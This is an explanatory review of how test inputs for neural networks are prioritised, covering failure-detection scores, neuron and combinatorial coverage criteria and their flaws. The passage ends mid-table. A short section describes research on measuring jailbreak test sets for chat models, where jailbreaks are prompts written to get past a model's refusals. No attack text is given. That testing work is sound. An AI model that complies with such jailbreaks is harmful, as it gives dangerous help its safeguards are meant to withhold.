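# Ranking tests for deep neural networks: distance from training data versus coverage

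## Why tests of a neural network have to be ranked

A deep neural network is a program that computes its answers from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure has adjusted on examples. Developers use these networks for tasks that nobody can write exact rules for, such as reading road scenes, sorting medical images and classifying text. To test a network, people run it on test inputs, such as images or sentences, and check its answers. A wrong answer is called a failure. Inputs are usually plentiful, but correct answers are scarce because people have to supply them. A single car camera, for example, records more than a thousand frames a minute. A tester with a hundred thousand images and money to check two thousand must therefore decide which ones to check first. Test prioritisation means ordering test inputs so that people label and check the most valuable ones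 earliest.

Researchers disagree about what makes a test input valuable. Their disagreement is partly about how a network works internally and partly about what a tester wants to conclude from the results.

### What a classifier computes

Most of the research concerns classifiers, networks that assign each input to one class from a fixed list. The inputs tend to be small images. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 89 studies, of which 64 used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 48 used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour photographs of vehicles and animals in ten classes.

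A classifier consists of layers of neurons. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard arrangement, in which an input layer receives the image, one or more hidden layers process it, and an output layer gives the result. A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, whose output is the neuron's activation. The training procedure, not a developer, finds the weights from training data, a large set of inputs that already carry their correct answers, or labels.

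Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, put this in symbols. If layer 1 applies the function g¹, layer 2 the function g² and so on, then layer l produces for an input x the list of numbers

fˡ(x) = gˡ(… g²(g¹(x))).

That list is the feature vector of x at layer l. A layer of three neurons with activations 0.2, 0 and 1.7 gives the feature vector (0.2, 0, 1.7); real layers have many more neurons. Feature vectors are useful for testing because a tester can measure the distance between them, and so can measure how far a new image lies from everything in the training data as the network processes it. The tester can choose which layer to use. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, follow a common practice and use the second-to-last layer.

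The output layer gives one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into class probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by their sum. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability. The probabilities add up to 1 but need not match how often the network is right. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (Byun, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a manipulated image that any person would recognise as an ostrich but that a network can classify as a panda with 99% confidence.

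### Why labels are the main cost

Running a trained network on one more image takes little time, which Feng and colleagues call negligible compared with the cost of manual labelling. This is true of the network itself, but some ranking methods add heavy computation. Li and colleagues dropped one coverage-based ordering from part of their comparison because it needed more than 100 hours on a single image classifier.

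Labels are expensive because people have to produce them. Byun and colleagues point out that if a cheap program could give the right answer, nobody would need the network. Software engineers call a source of correct outputs an oracle, and the difficulty of finding one the oracle problem. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, regard machine learning as a particularly bad case of it. Several annotators usually check one another's work, and in fields such as medical diagnosis they have to be specialists.

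*Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy* (Kim, Feldt and colleagues, 2020) estimates the cost of labelling images for a network at Hyundai that assigns every pixel of a road image to a class such as lane, vehicle or road surface. Hyundai kept its own figures confidential, so the estimate uses Google Cloud's public prices, which started at 0.87 US dollars for each image region labelled by one worker. A typical image had five to ten regions, and the paper assumes three workers per image to guard against mistakes, so each image needs 15 to 30 paid labels. At 24 frames a second, labelling one second of driving video would cost roughly 300 to 600 dollars. By the same arithmetic, labelling the 2,186 images in the study's first test set would cost about 29,000 to 57,000 dollars. Pixel-by-pixel labelling was the most expensive image task on Google's list. Naming the one main object in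 a picture costs less, but the total still rises with the number of images.

Some testing methods don't need human labels. In metamorphic testing, a tester alters an image slightly, say by adding rain, and expects the same answer. In differential testing, a tester runs several networks on the same input and looks for disagreement. Guo and colleagues describe both as ways around the missing oracle. But both methods detect only inconsistency. A network that misreads a sign in the same way with and without rain passes the metamorphic test, and somebody still has to look at the sign to find the failure.

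### Ordering, selecting and judging adequacy

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before neural networks, when their test suites grew too large to rerun after every change to a program. Yoo and Harman (2007), in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, define prioritisation for a test set T and a function f that gives each possible order of the tests a value. The task is to find an order with the highest value, without discarding any tests. They assume that the run may stop at any point, so the early part of the order has to be good wherever testing stops.

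Selection keeps part of the test set and drops the rest. A tester who has ranked the inputs can select the first n, but Yoo and Harman note that this may not be the best choice. A selection only has to work for one value of n, rather than for every value as a ranking does. For example, if a network misclassifies two nearly identical images, both may belong near the top of a ranking by likely failure, but a tester who can label only ten inputs learns little from the second.

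Which inputs to select also depends on the purpose. Guo and colleagues distinguish choosing inputs for retraining the network from choosing a small set to estimate its accuracy, and the two aims can conflict. If a network answers 9,500 of 10,000 inputs correctly, a perfect ranking by failure puts the 500 failures first. A tester who labels those 500 and treats them as a fair sample will estimate the network's accuracy at 0% instead of 95%.

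A test set is adequate if, as a whole, it reaches enough of what it ought to reach. Testers usually measure adequacy with a coverage criterion, a rule that lists targets and gives the share of them that the tests reach. For an ordinary program, the targets may be statements of code, and tests that execute 80 out of 100 statements have 80% statement coverage. Guo and colleagues write that coverage for networks both measures adequacy and provides feedback that steers the testing. In this second use, called coverage-driven testing, a tester chooses or generates inputs to increase coverage.

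That double role makes the tasks easy to confuse. Feng and colleagues object that coverage criteria for networks were designed to measure adequacy, and that some give no way to distinguish one test input from another, which ranking requires. Researchers have also moved measures other than neuron coverage from one task to the other. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed scoring how unlike the training data an input's activations are, and argued that a good test set should spread across the scores, from familiar inputs to strange ones. A year later, Byun and colleagues used one of these scores to put the most surprising inputs first. Evidence that a well-spread test set works does not show that starting with the strangest inputs works, or the reverse.

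### Scoring an order

The standard score for an order is APFD, the average percentage of faults detected. Researchers compute it on data that already have labels, so that they know where the failures stand. With N test inputs, of which M are failures,

APFD = 1 − (sum of the failures' positions)/(N·M) + 1/(2N).

If 2 of 10 inputs are failures and they are at positions 1 and 3, the positions add up to 4, and the score is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85. If they are at positions 8 and 10, the sum is 18 and the score is 0.15. In a random order, each failure is on average at position (N + 1)/2, which gives a score of exactly 0.5. Papers often print the score as a percentage, in which case any useful method has to score above 50.

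If the network fails any test, no order can score 1. The best possible order puts all the failures first and scores 1 − M/(2N), which is 0.90 in the example. Because this maximum depends on the failure rate, scores are hard to compare between networks. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 80.30% of its test set, so no order of that set can score above about 0.90. Their classifier for DBPedia, a collection of texts drawn from Wikipedia, is right on 99.03%, so the maximum is about 0.995. A score of 0.88 is therefore close to the maximum for CIFAR-10 but well below it for DBPedia.

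APFD also depends only on the sum of the failures' positions. Failures at 1 and 9 and failures at 4 and 6 both score 0.55, but a tester who can label only three tests finds one failure in the first order and none in the second. Li and colleagues therefore also report the number of failures found within a fixed labeling budget, divided by the budget or the total number of failures, whichever is smaller. With a budget of three labels, the two orders score 0.5 and 0.

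In practice, the tester doesn't know the right labelling budget in advance. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stopping rule based on cost and benefit: if a label costs c and a discovered failure is worth v, the tester should stop once the estimated rate of new failures per label drops below c/v. For example, with labels at $1 and failures worth $20, the tester should stop when fewer than one in twenty further labels is likely to reveal a failure. In the paper's experiments, the rule found 65–84% of the failures with 9–31% of the labelling budget. The rule needs a ranking that puts failures near the front, because in a random order the rate of new failures stays close to the network's overall error rate and doesn't fall.

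### What dependability means

APFD counts every failure alike, whether the network has mistaken a cat for a dog or a stop sign for a speed limit. People who must decide whether to put a network in a car need to know more than that, and their vocabulary comes mostly from a taxonomy of 2004. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define dependability as the "ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". They add a definition that gives a test for it: a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than its users can accept. Dependability has five attributes:

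- availability, readiness for correct service;
- reliability, continuity of correct service;
- safety, the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment;
- integrity, the absence of improper alterations to the system;
- maintainability, the ability to undergo changes and repairs.

Tests of a network's answers bear mainly on reliability and safety.

The taxonomy also distinguishes three terms that the testing literature tends to confuse. A failure occurs when the service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. APFD was developed for testing ordinary programs, and the faults in its name are defects in the code. Papers on neural networks apply the score to misclassified inputs and often call each one a fault, but in the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, a misclassification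 is a failure of the network. The underlying fault might be a lack of snow-covered signs in the training data, which can produce hundreds of failures. For the car as a whole, the misread sign is only an error inside one component, and it becomes a failure if nothing else on board catches it.

Avižienis and colleagues list several means of attaining dependability, two of which directly concern testing. Fault removal reduces the number and severity of faults. Fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain, how often they will cause problems, and with what consequences. Ranking failing tests first helps with fault removal, since developers can study the failures and retrain the network. Forecasting also requires the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in actual use.

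### Two ideas of a valuable test

Testers who use coverage look for neurons that their tests have not yet activated, or for combinations of conditions, such as rain at night on a motorway, that no test contains. They assume, as Guo and colleagues put it, that exploring more of the network's behaviour makes errors more likely to turn up. Testers who use distance look for inputs far from the training data, where the network has to extrapolate. Kim, Feldt and Yoo argue that networks are more prone to error on such unfamiliar inputs. Cheng and colleagues, who rank tests by distance, argue that coverage-based orderings are not "property-oriented", meaning that they have no direct relation to any attribute of dependability. The two approaches can lead testers to label different images next. An ordinary street scene may be the first to activate some neuron strongly and still lie close to the training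 data, while another image may activate only neurons that earlier tests have already activated, but in a combination far from any produced by the training data. A third approach, output uncertainty, ranks inputs by how uncertain the class probabilities are, so an input with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 comes before one with 0.9 and 0.1.

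## Covering the network's neurons

The case for covering a network's internal states starts from ordinary software testing. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites the European space standard ECSS-E-ST-40C, which requires tests to execute every statement of the code for software at two levels of criticality. Tests cannot reveal a fault in a statement they never execute. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves for a single 32-bit value, one of about four billion. Random tests will almost certainly miss that value, but a coverage report will show that they never entered the branch that handles it.

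Both teams give much the same explanation of how a network's failures can go unnoticed. Few photographs show a red nose, so ordinary tests rarely activate the neurons that respond to noses together with those that respond to red. If the network mistakes red-nosed clowns for cars, the tester may never find out. Accuracy on a test set doesn't help, because it depends on how representative the set is. Ma and colleagues argue that tests spread over different internal states are more likely to reveal different defects than the same number of tests from one region of those states.

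Coverage also gives the tester a finite goal. A tester who has found no failures in a thousand images can't tell whether the network is good or the images were repetitive. A coverage report lists the parts of the network the tests haven't exercised, and the team can agree in advance on a percentage at which to stop. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, expect such criteria to enter certification procedures for safety-critical systems more readily than others, because they resemble those engineers already use.

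### Neuron coverage

Statement coverage itself is useless for a network, because almost every input runs the same code and only the numbers differ. In most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, one random input executed 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. They therefore proposed counting neurons instead. If φ(x, n) is the activation of neuron n for input x, T is the test set, N is the set of neurons and t is a threshold that the tester picks, then

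neuron coverage = |{n in N : φ(x, n) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|.

In their small illustration, a picture of a red car activates five of eight neurons, so its coverage is 5/8, or 62.5%.

The analogy between neurons and statements is closest when the threshold t is 0. Many networks use an activation function called ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. A neuron that outputs 0 contributes nothing to the next layer, so a bad weight on one of its outgoing connections cannot affect the answer, just as a fault in an unexecuted statement cannot. The analogy is weaker with a higher threshold, because a neuron that counts as inactive may still contribute to the next layer.

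The threshold t = 0 is also the easiest to satisfy. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that a few training images can bring neuron coverage to 100%. Usman and colleagues ran the 10,000 standard MNIST test images through LeNet-1, a small digit classifier. Coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, 61.9% at 0.2, 30.95% at 0.5 and 23.81% at 0.75. Only the threshold changed, so a coverage figure of 24% is of little use for judging a test set without the threshold.

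Pei and colleagues used the criterion to generate tests. Their program takes an unlabelled image and changes its pixels step by step, both to push an inactive neuron over the threshold and to make one of several similar networks disagree with the others. It found thousands of disagreements across 15 networks. In one, a driving network steered correctly on a road photograph but steered into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy. The program's inputs reached 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs. But because the program also searches for disagreement directly, the disagreements it found are weak evidence that coverage helps expose errors. Pei and colleagues also warn that high neuron coverage alone may not induce many errors.

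### Ranges, boundaries and the most active neurons

Usman and colleagues note a further difference from ordinary programs: nearly every test exercises nearly every neuron, and the network's behaviour changes because the activations have different sizes. A yes-or-no count discards those sizes. Ma and colleagues keep some of that information by running the training data through the network and recording each neuron's lowest and highest activation, low and high. They call the interval between them the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region, and they define several criteria on this basis:

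- k-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's interval into k equal sections and gives the share of all k·|N| sections that the tests reach.
- Neuron boundary coverage has two targets per neuron, an activation below low and one above high, and gives the share of these 2·|N| targets that the tests reach.
- Strong neuron activation coverage uses only the upper target, so it divides by |N|.
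- Top-k neuron coverage needs no intervals. It gives the share of neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.

Ma and colleagues also count top-k patterns, the distinct combinations of the k most active neurons in each layer that the tests produce. On large networks this count is not very informative, because almost every input can produce its own pattern. When they ran 5,000 ImageNet photographs through the VGG-19 network, they obtained 4,999 patterns even with k = 1. Later researchers have defined targets over combinations of neurons in a layer (t-way coverage) and over intervals of a score for how unfamiliar an input is (surprise coverage).

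A layer of four neurons is enough to show how far these figures can diverge. Suppose that each neuron's activation ranged from 0 to 1 on the training data, and that three test inputs produce these activations:

| Input | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.3 |

With a threshold of 0.5, A activates n1, n2 and n3, B activates n1 and n2, and C activates n4. Together they activate all four neurons, so neuron coverage is 100%.

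For k-multisection coverage with k = 4, the sections are 0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1, which makes 16 targets. The tests reach two sections of n1 (0.9 and 0.8 lie in the same one), three of n2, three of n3 and one of n4. The activation of 1.3 doesn't count because it lies outside the interval. Coverage is 9/16, or about 56%.

Boundary coverage has eight targets, and the tests reach only the upper one of n4, so the score is 1/8, or 12.5%. If the layer uses ReLU, no activation can fall below 0, so the four lower targets are unreachable and no test set can score above 50%.

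Published coverage figures also differ, even for the same criterion. Using the standard MNIST test images and a LeNet-1 network, Ma and colleagues report boundary coverage of 43.3%, while Usman and colleagues report 0.87%. The two networks may have different weights, or the programs may compute the boundaries differently. A target such as "80% coverage" therefore means little unless the team specifies the criterion, its settings and the implementation.

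### Pairs of neurons and the aircraft criterion

Developers of the most critical aircraft software use a stricter criterion than statement coverage: modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. It requires tests to show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Sun and colleagues illustrate it with the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4", for which four tests suffice:

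| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, and the decision flips. Tests 3 and 4 isolate b = 0 in the same way, and tests 1 and 4 isolate c ≠ 4. The first two tests alone would make each condition and the decision true once and false once, but they wouldn't show which condition affected the decision.

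Sun and colleagues carry this over to networks by treating a neuron as a decision and the neurons of the previous layer as its conditions. Two inputs achieve sign-sign coverage of a pair of neurons if changing from one input to the other switches the earlier neuron between active and inactive, switches no other neuron in its layer, and switches the later neuron too. In value-sign coverage, the earlier neuron changes by an amount the developer considers significant and no neuron in its layer switches, but the later neuron does. The other two criteria are sign-value and value-value coverage.

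The adaptation isolates causes less well than the original because a neuron's activation can change without the neuron switching between active and inactive, whereas a true-or-false condition can change only by switching. This happens in Sun and colleagues' own example of sign-sign coverage. Between their two inputs, the sums that enter the ReLU functions of a three-neuron layer go from (0.4, 0, −0.1) to (−1, 2, −1). Only the first neuron switches, since their rule treats a sum of 0 as active. A neuron in the next layer, which weights the three activations by 2, −7 and 1, goes from 0.8 to −14 and so switches too. But the −14 comes entirely from the second neuron, whose activation rose from 0 to 2. If only the first neuron had changed, the later neuron's sum would have been 0, and it would have stayed active.

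Sign-sign coverage is hard to satisfy. When Usman and colleagues applied this family of criteria to groups of neurons in LeNet-1, the standard test set reached 100% value-value coverage but only 5.77% sign-sign coverage. Measuring sign-sign coverage also takes a lot of computation, because the tester has to compare tests in pairs. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) left it out of the main comparison for that reason. In a small separate check, test sets with higher sign-sign coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial images, which are images altered slightly to make the network err (correlation −0.54).

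### From a coverage figure to an order

Researchers have borrowed two ways of turning a coverage figure into an order from the testing of ordinary programs.

The coverage-total method (CTM) ranks tests by how much each covers on its own. In the toy layer, with neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.5, A covers three neurons, B covers two and C covers one, so the order is A, B, C. The coverage-additional method (CAM) starts with the same test, then repeatedly picks the remaining test that covers the most neurons missed by earlier picks. After A, B covers no new neurons and C covers n4, so the order is A, C, B.

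CAM favours variety because it counts each target only once. B resembles A but covers fewer neurons, and CTM ranks it second because of neurons that A has already covered. In a set of driving images, CTM can fill the top of the list with near-identical frames of one busy street, whereas CAM turns to other scenes once the first frame has covered the targets that the street's frames can reach. For any criterion that counts the targets reached, the first n tests in a CAM order provably reach at least 63% as many targets as the best possible choice of n tests.

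CTM fails with some criteria. Under top-k coverage, all tests tie, because every input has exactly k most-active neurons in each layer. Under k-multisection coverage, an input covers one section for each neuron whose activation stays within its training range. CTM therefore ranks inputs that push a neuron outside that range below all others, which is almost the opposite of what a tester would want. In the toy layer, A and B cover four sections each and C covers three, so CTM ranks C last, although C is the only input that produces an activation outside the training range. CAM ranks C second, because it covers three new sections and B covers only two.

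CAM is slower than CTM, which scores each of n tests once and sorts the results. CAM rescores all the remaining tests after every pick, so a full order takes n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2 scorings. That is about 50 million for 10,000 tests and 5 billion for 100,000. In VGG-19, each scoring involves more than 16,000 neurons. A tester who can label only 2,000 of 100,000 images can stop after 2,000 picks, which reduces the total to about 200 million scorings.

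CAM also stops distinguishing between tests once the selected ones have covered every target that the test set can reach, because no remaining test adds coverage. With neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, that can happen after a handful of images. The tester must then either clear the record of covered targets and start again, or order the rest by CTM. Neither method uses any information about whether the network's answer is likely to be wrong, so their orders put failures early only when failures happen to come with unusual activations.

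### What a coverage criterion has to satisfy

Thresholds and sections are arbitrary, and a newer criterion, Neural Coverage (NLC), does without them. Yuan and colleagues proposed it in 2023 together with eight requirements for coverage criteria. Among other things, a criterion should describe activations as the continuous quantities they are, take account of correlations between neurons, and need no settings. NLC measures how widely activations spread. For a single neuron it is the variance, the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. For a layer of m neurons it is

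NLC of the layer = (1/m²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|,

where cov(i, j) is the covariance of neurons i and j, which measures how far they rise and fall together, and cov(i, i) is the variance of neuron i. The network's score is the sum over its layers.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that this is no longer a coverage criterion. They hold that a coverage criterion f must have three properties. It must be monotone, meaning that if test set Y contains all of test set X, then f(X) ≤ f(Y), because a new test cannot undo what earlier tests have exercised. Its value must not depend on the order in which the tests run. It must also have an upper bound, because otherwise a tester can't express coverage as a percentage of a goal or know when to stop.

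NLC is not monotone, meaning that adding tests can lower its score. Kim and colleagues give the example of one neuron and two tests that produce activations of +10 and −10, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, although the larger test set exercises everything the smaller one did and may be better. Yuan and colleagues had noticed the problem and proposed updating the score only when a test raises it, but this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If the ±10 tests come first, the method ignores the ±5 tests and the score stays at 100, whereas if the ±5 tests come first, it keeps all four and the score ends at 62.5.

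The effect also occurs in real networks. Kim and colleagues computed the repaired score for three image classifiers, shuffling the same test set 20 times. The lowest score was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. A 5% rise in coverage after adding a batch of tests might therefore be no larger than the change from shuffling the old ones. Summing over layers is also a problem, because the last layer supplied over 89% of the total in every network they examined. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, as coverage tools for ordinary programs do for each file.

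Neuron coverage and the DeepGauge percentages have all three properties because they divide the activations into a fixed list of targets and count the ones that the tests have reached. NLC does not divide activations this way, and it lacks the full set of properties. Kim and colleagues allow that a continuous criterion could be developed that is monotone and independent of order, perhaps by measuring the volume that the activations fill, but nobody has shown a practical one. This matters for ranking because CAM depends on how much coverage each test adds, and under plain NLC a useful test can lower the score.

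A criterion can meet the requirements and still be uninformative. Neuron coverage at a threshold of 0 is monotone, independent of order and bounded, but a few images can bring it to its maximum. Having an upper bound also doesn't establish how much coverage is enough. Kim and colleagues concede that 100% is often impractical even for ordinary programs, so the testing team has to choose the level itself.

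### Language models

Unlike the image classifiers described so far, language models use the transformer, an architecture that relates every word of a text to the others. The survey by Guo and colleagues, which covers work up to April 2025, lists dozens of criteria for image-style networks and only one designed for transformers. Two studies from 2026 tested how well the older criteria apply to transformers.

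*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied neuron coverage, the DeepGauge criteria based on training ranges, NLC and a criterion based on causal links between neurons to models including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. These models are small and old by current standards; the largest, Llama-2, has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023. Each word in a text produces a set of activations, and the study averages these over the text, which can hide a neuron's strong response to a single word.

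Ren and colleagues' main experiment controls for the effect of adding any new inputs, which earlier work had often neglected. Ma and colleagues had found that coverage rises when adversarial images are added to a test set, but adding 10,000 images of any kind to 10,000 others would tend to raise it. Ren and colleagues therefore started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered copies of each. In one copy, small changes to letters or words flipped the model's answer. In the other, similar changes left the answer as it was. Adding the failing copies raised boundary coverage in the Llama-type models by 22.1 percentage points, while adding the harmless copies raised it by 21.6. Across all criteria and models, failing texts added only about 0.3 points more than harmless ones. Many of these differences were statistically significant, so the criteria are somewhat sensitive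 to failure, but almost all of the increase came from the texts being new.

Some criteria could not rise because they were already at their maximum. In BERT, neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.25 was 100% before any altered text was added. NLC fell every time the failing texts were added, as the variance example would suggest. Coverage reflected variety better, rising with the spread of the texts in 26 of 33 configurations and with the balance between classes in 30. When Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide how new tests were generated, the number of adversarial texts rose by only 3% to 5%.

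Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, consider a different kind of failure, in which a chat model complies with a harmful request. Testers look for these failures with jailbreaks, prompts written to get past the model's refusals. Wei and colleagues argue that the older criteria are a poor fit. Some require each neuron's range over the training data, which is impractical to measure when the data are as large as a language model's. (Ren and colleagues could use these criteria because they had trained their models further on modest, known datasets.) Most neurons in a language model also have nothing to do with safety, so a neuron count rises with any change of subject.

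The experiments support the second complaint. Wei and colleagues took sets of harmful prompts from the SorryBench benchmark and added harmless, everyday requests, which are worthless as safety tests. This raised coverage by 21.56%, averaged over five neuron-level criteria and three 7-billion-parameter models, while adding the same number of further harmful prompts raised it by about 9%. A tester who followed these criteria would therefore label the harmless requests first.

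Their replacement keeps the idea of coverage but changes the targets. From 100 harmful prompts they compute the average feature vector μ in the model's middle layers and, by principal component analysis, the 64 directions v₁, …, v₆₄ along which the prompts' feature vectors vary most. A new prompt x with feature vector h(x) then has 64 concept activations,

fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ),

and these take the place of neurons. One of the six resulting criteria counts the concepts that some prompt activates above a threshold, as neuron coverage does. Others use intervals of activation, pairs of concepts that are active together, or clusters of similar prompts. Under the average of all six, the harmless requests raised coverage by 0.76%. On a second benchmark, ORBench, adding successful jailbreaks raised it by 17.89%, against 12.89% for the neuron-level criteria.

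This deals with the irrelevant neurons, but it requires the tester to decide beforehand what is relevant. The 64 directions come from 100 prompts that the tester chose, so a kind of harm that none of those prompts covers may have no direction of its own. A test set could then score close to 100% without any prompts about that harm. The directions also capture whatever makes harmful prompts differ from one another, which may include topic or length as well as danger. On SorryBench, successful jailbreaks raised the new average by about 7.7% and ordinary additional harmful prompts raised it by about 5.8%, so the criteria are much better at discarding irrelevant prompts than at identifying those that make the model fail.

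## Covering combinations of neurons and of operating conditions

Neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time, so it can miss combinations of them. Pei and colleagues argued for it with the example of a red-nosed clown. However, a picture of a red car and one of an ordinary face would together cover the neurons for red and those for noses, even though neither picture activates both groups at once. Combinatorial testing, which engineers developed for ordinary programs, aims to cover such combinations.

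### Why a few interacting conditions may be enough

A program with 20 inputs of 10 values each has 10²⁰ possible input combinations, far more than anyone can run. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, asked how many conditions have to coincide before a program fails. In their example of two interacting conditions, a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes.

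They compared failure records from several kinds of software. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices, 109 had reports detailed enough to analyse. Testing every pair of parameter settings would have detected 97% of the flaws in those cases, and the most complicated flaw took a combination of four conditions to trigger. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on the planning software of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, where it exposed over 80% of some kinds of bug but only about half of the engine and interface bugs.

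If no failure requires more than t conditions, a tester only needs to try every combination of values for every choice of t variables. The share of these combinations that a test set contains is its t-way coverage. Coverage rises quickly as tests are added because each test contains many combinations. For example, a test with 20 variables contains 190 pairs of values. If each variable has ten possible values, there are 19,000 possible pairs, and one tool covers them all with 180 tests. Covering every combination of four values takes about 20,000 tests.

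NIST, the US standards institute where much of this work began, now calls the pattern the interaction rule. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six values but adds that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. An older NIST summary, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

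All of these failure records come from ordinary software, and the rule may not carry over to networks. A typical fault in a program sits in a branch that checks a few conditions, such as "altitude = 0 and volume < 2.2". A network has no such branches, and each of its neurons adds up many inputs. Kuhn and colleagues also limit the rule to variables with a small set of discrete values. For continuous variables, testers have to group the values into classes and assume that a system that handles one member of a class handles the others. Adversarial images show that this assumption can fail badly for a network, since two pictures that look the same to a person can get different answers.

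Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, point out that accidents tend to involve several conditions, as when a camera failed to recognise a white truck against its background. The truck's colour mattered only in combination with the background. Combinations are therefore still plausible targets for testing, but this doesn't establish that combinations of two, or even six, conditions are enough.

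### On and off patterns within a layer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, treat the neurons of a layer as the variables. Each neuron has two values: on if its activation is above 0, off otherwise. Their tool, DeepCT, computes two main figures:

- Sparse t-way coverage is the share of groups of t neurons for which the tests produce all 2ᵗ on/off patterns.
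- Dense t-way coverage is the share of all patterns, over all groups of t neurons, that the tests produce.

Their example has four neurons and four tests:

| Test | n1 | n2 | n3 | n4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | off | on |
| 3 | on | off | on | off |
| 4 | on | on | on | on |

The four neurons form six pairs with four patterns each, for 24 targets in total. Neurons n1 and n3 always switch together, as do n2 and n4, so each of these two pairs shows only two of its four patterns, while the other four pairs show all four. Sparse coverage is therefore 4/6, or about 67%, and dense coverage is 20/24, or about 83%. Test 4 alone would have brought plain neuron coverage to 100%.

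Dense coverage is more useful than sparse coverage for ranking. Each test shows one pattern per pair, so no pair can be complete before the fourth test. In the example, sparse coverage stays at 0 for three tests and then jumps to 67%, so the coverage-additional method has no basis for choosing the first three tests. Dense coverage rises with each test, from 25% to 46%, 67% and 83%.

Limiting the targets to pairs of neurons keeps their number manageable. A layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ on/off patterns, roughly 10⁷⁷, but only 32,640 pairs. Each pair has four patterns, which makes 130,560 targets. Triples raise the number to about 22 million. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) defines the same measure as dense coverage but calls it neuron k-activation.

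Ma and colleagues tried DeepCT on two small digit classifiers. They made 10,000 random alterations of each of 1,000 correctly classified MNIST images, changing each pixel by at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This produced misclassified copies of 266 images. They drew 50 of the remaining 734 and used a solver to compute small alterations that would produce the missing neuron patterns. For both networks, the solver's tests included misclassified copies of all 50 images.

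Ma and colleagues conclude that the finding about few interacting parameters might also apply to networks, but their experiment is weak evidence for that. It covered only pairs, so it can't show whether triples would have exposed more. The comparison was also biased against random alteration, which had already failed on all 50 images. And the solver uses the network's weights, which random alteration ignores, so its success may owe little to targeting neuron pairs. A fairer test would give the same solver different targets. They also doubt that the solver would cope with networks of practical size.

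### Naming the operating conditions

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018), in *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems*, object to internal coverage in general because developers can't decide what a neuron means and can only try to work it out afterwards. If a coverage report shows that no test has switched neuron 17 on while neuron 203 was off, the tester still doesn't know what picture to look for. They propose covering conditions that people can name instead. If no test shows a curvy road in the rain, somebody can go and film one.

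The dependability paper by Cheng and colleagues has a small example. It uses three conditions: weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), surface (stone, mud or tarmac) and road shape (straight or curvy). Weather and surface form 9 pairs of values, weather and shape 6, and surface and shape 6, which makes 21 cells to fill. Image 1 is (sunny, stone, straight), image 2 is (rainy, tarmac, curvy) and image 3 is (cloudy, mud, curvy):

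| | Stone | Mud | Tarmac | Straight | Curvy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | image 1 | empty | empty | image 1 | empty |
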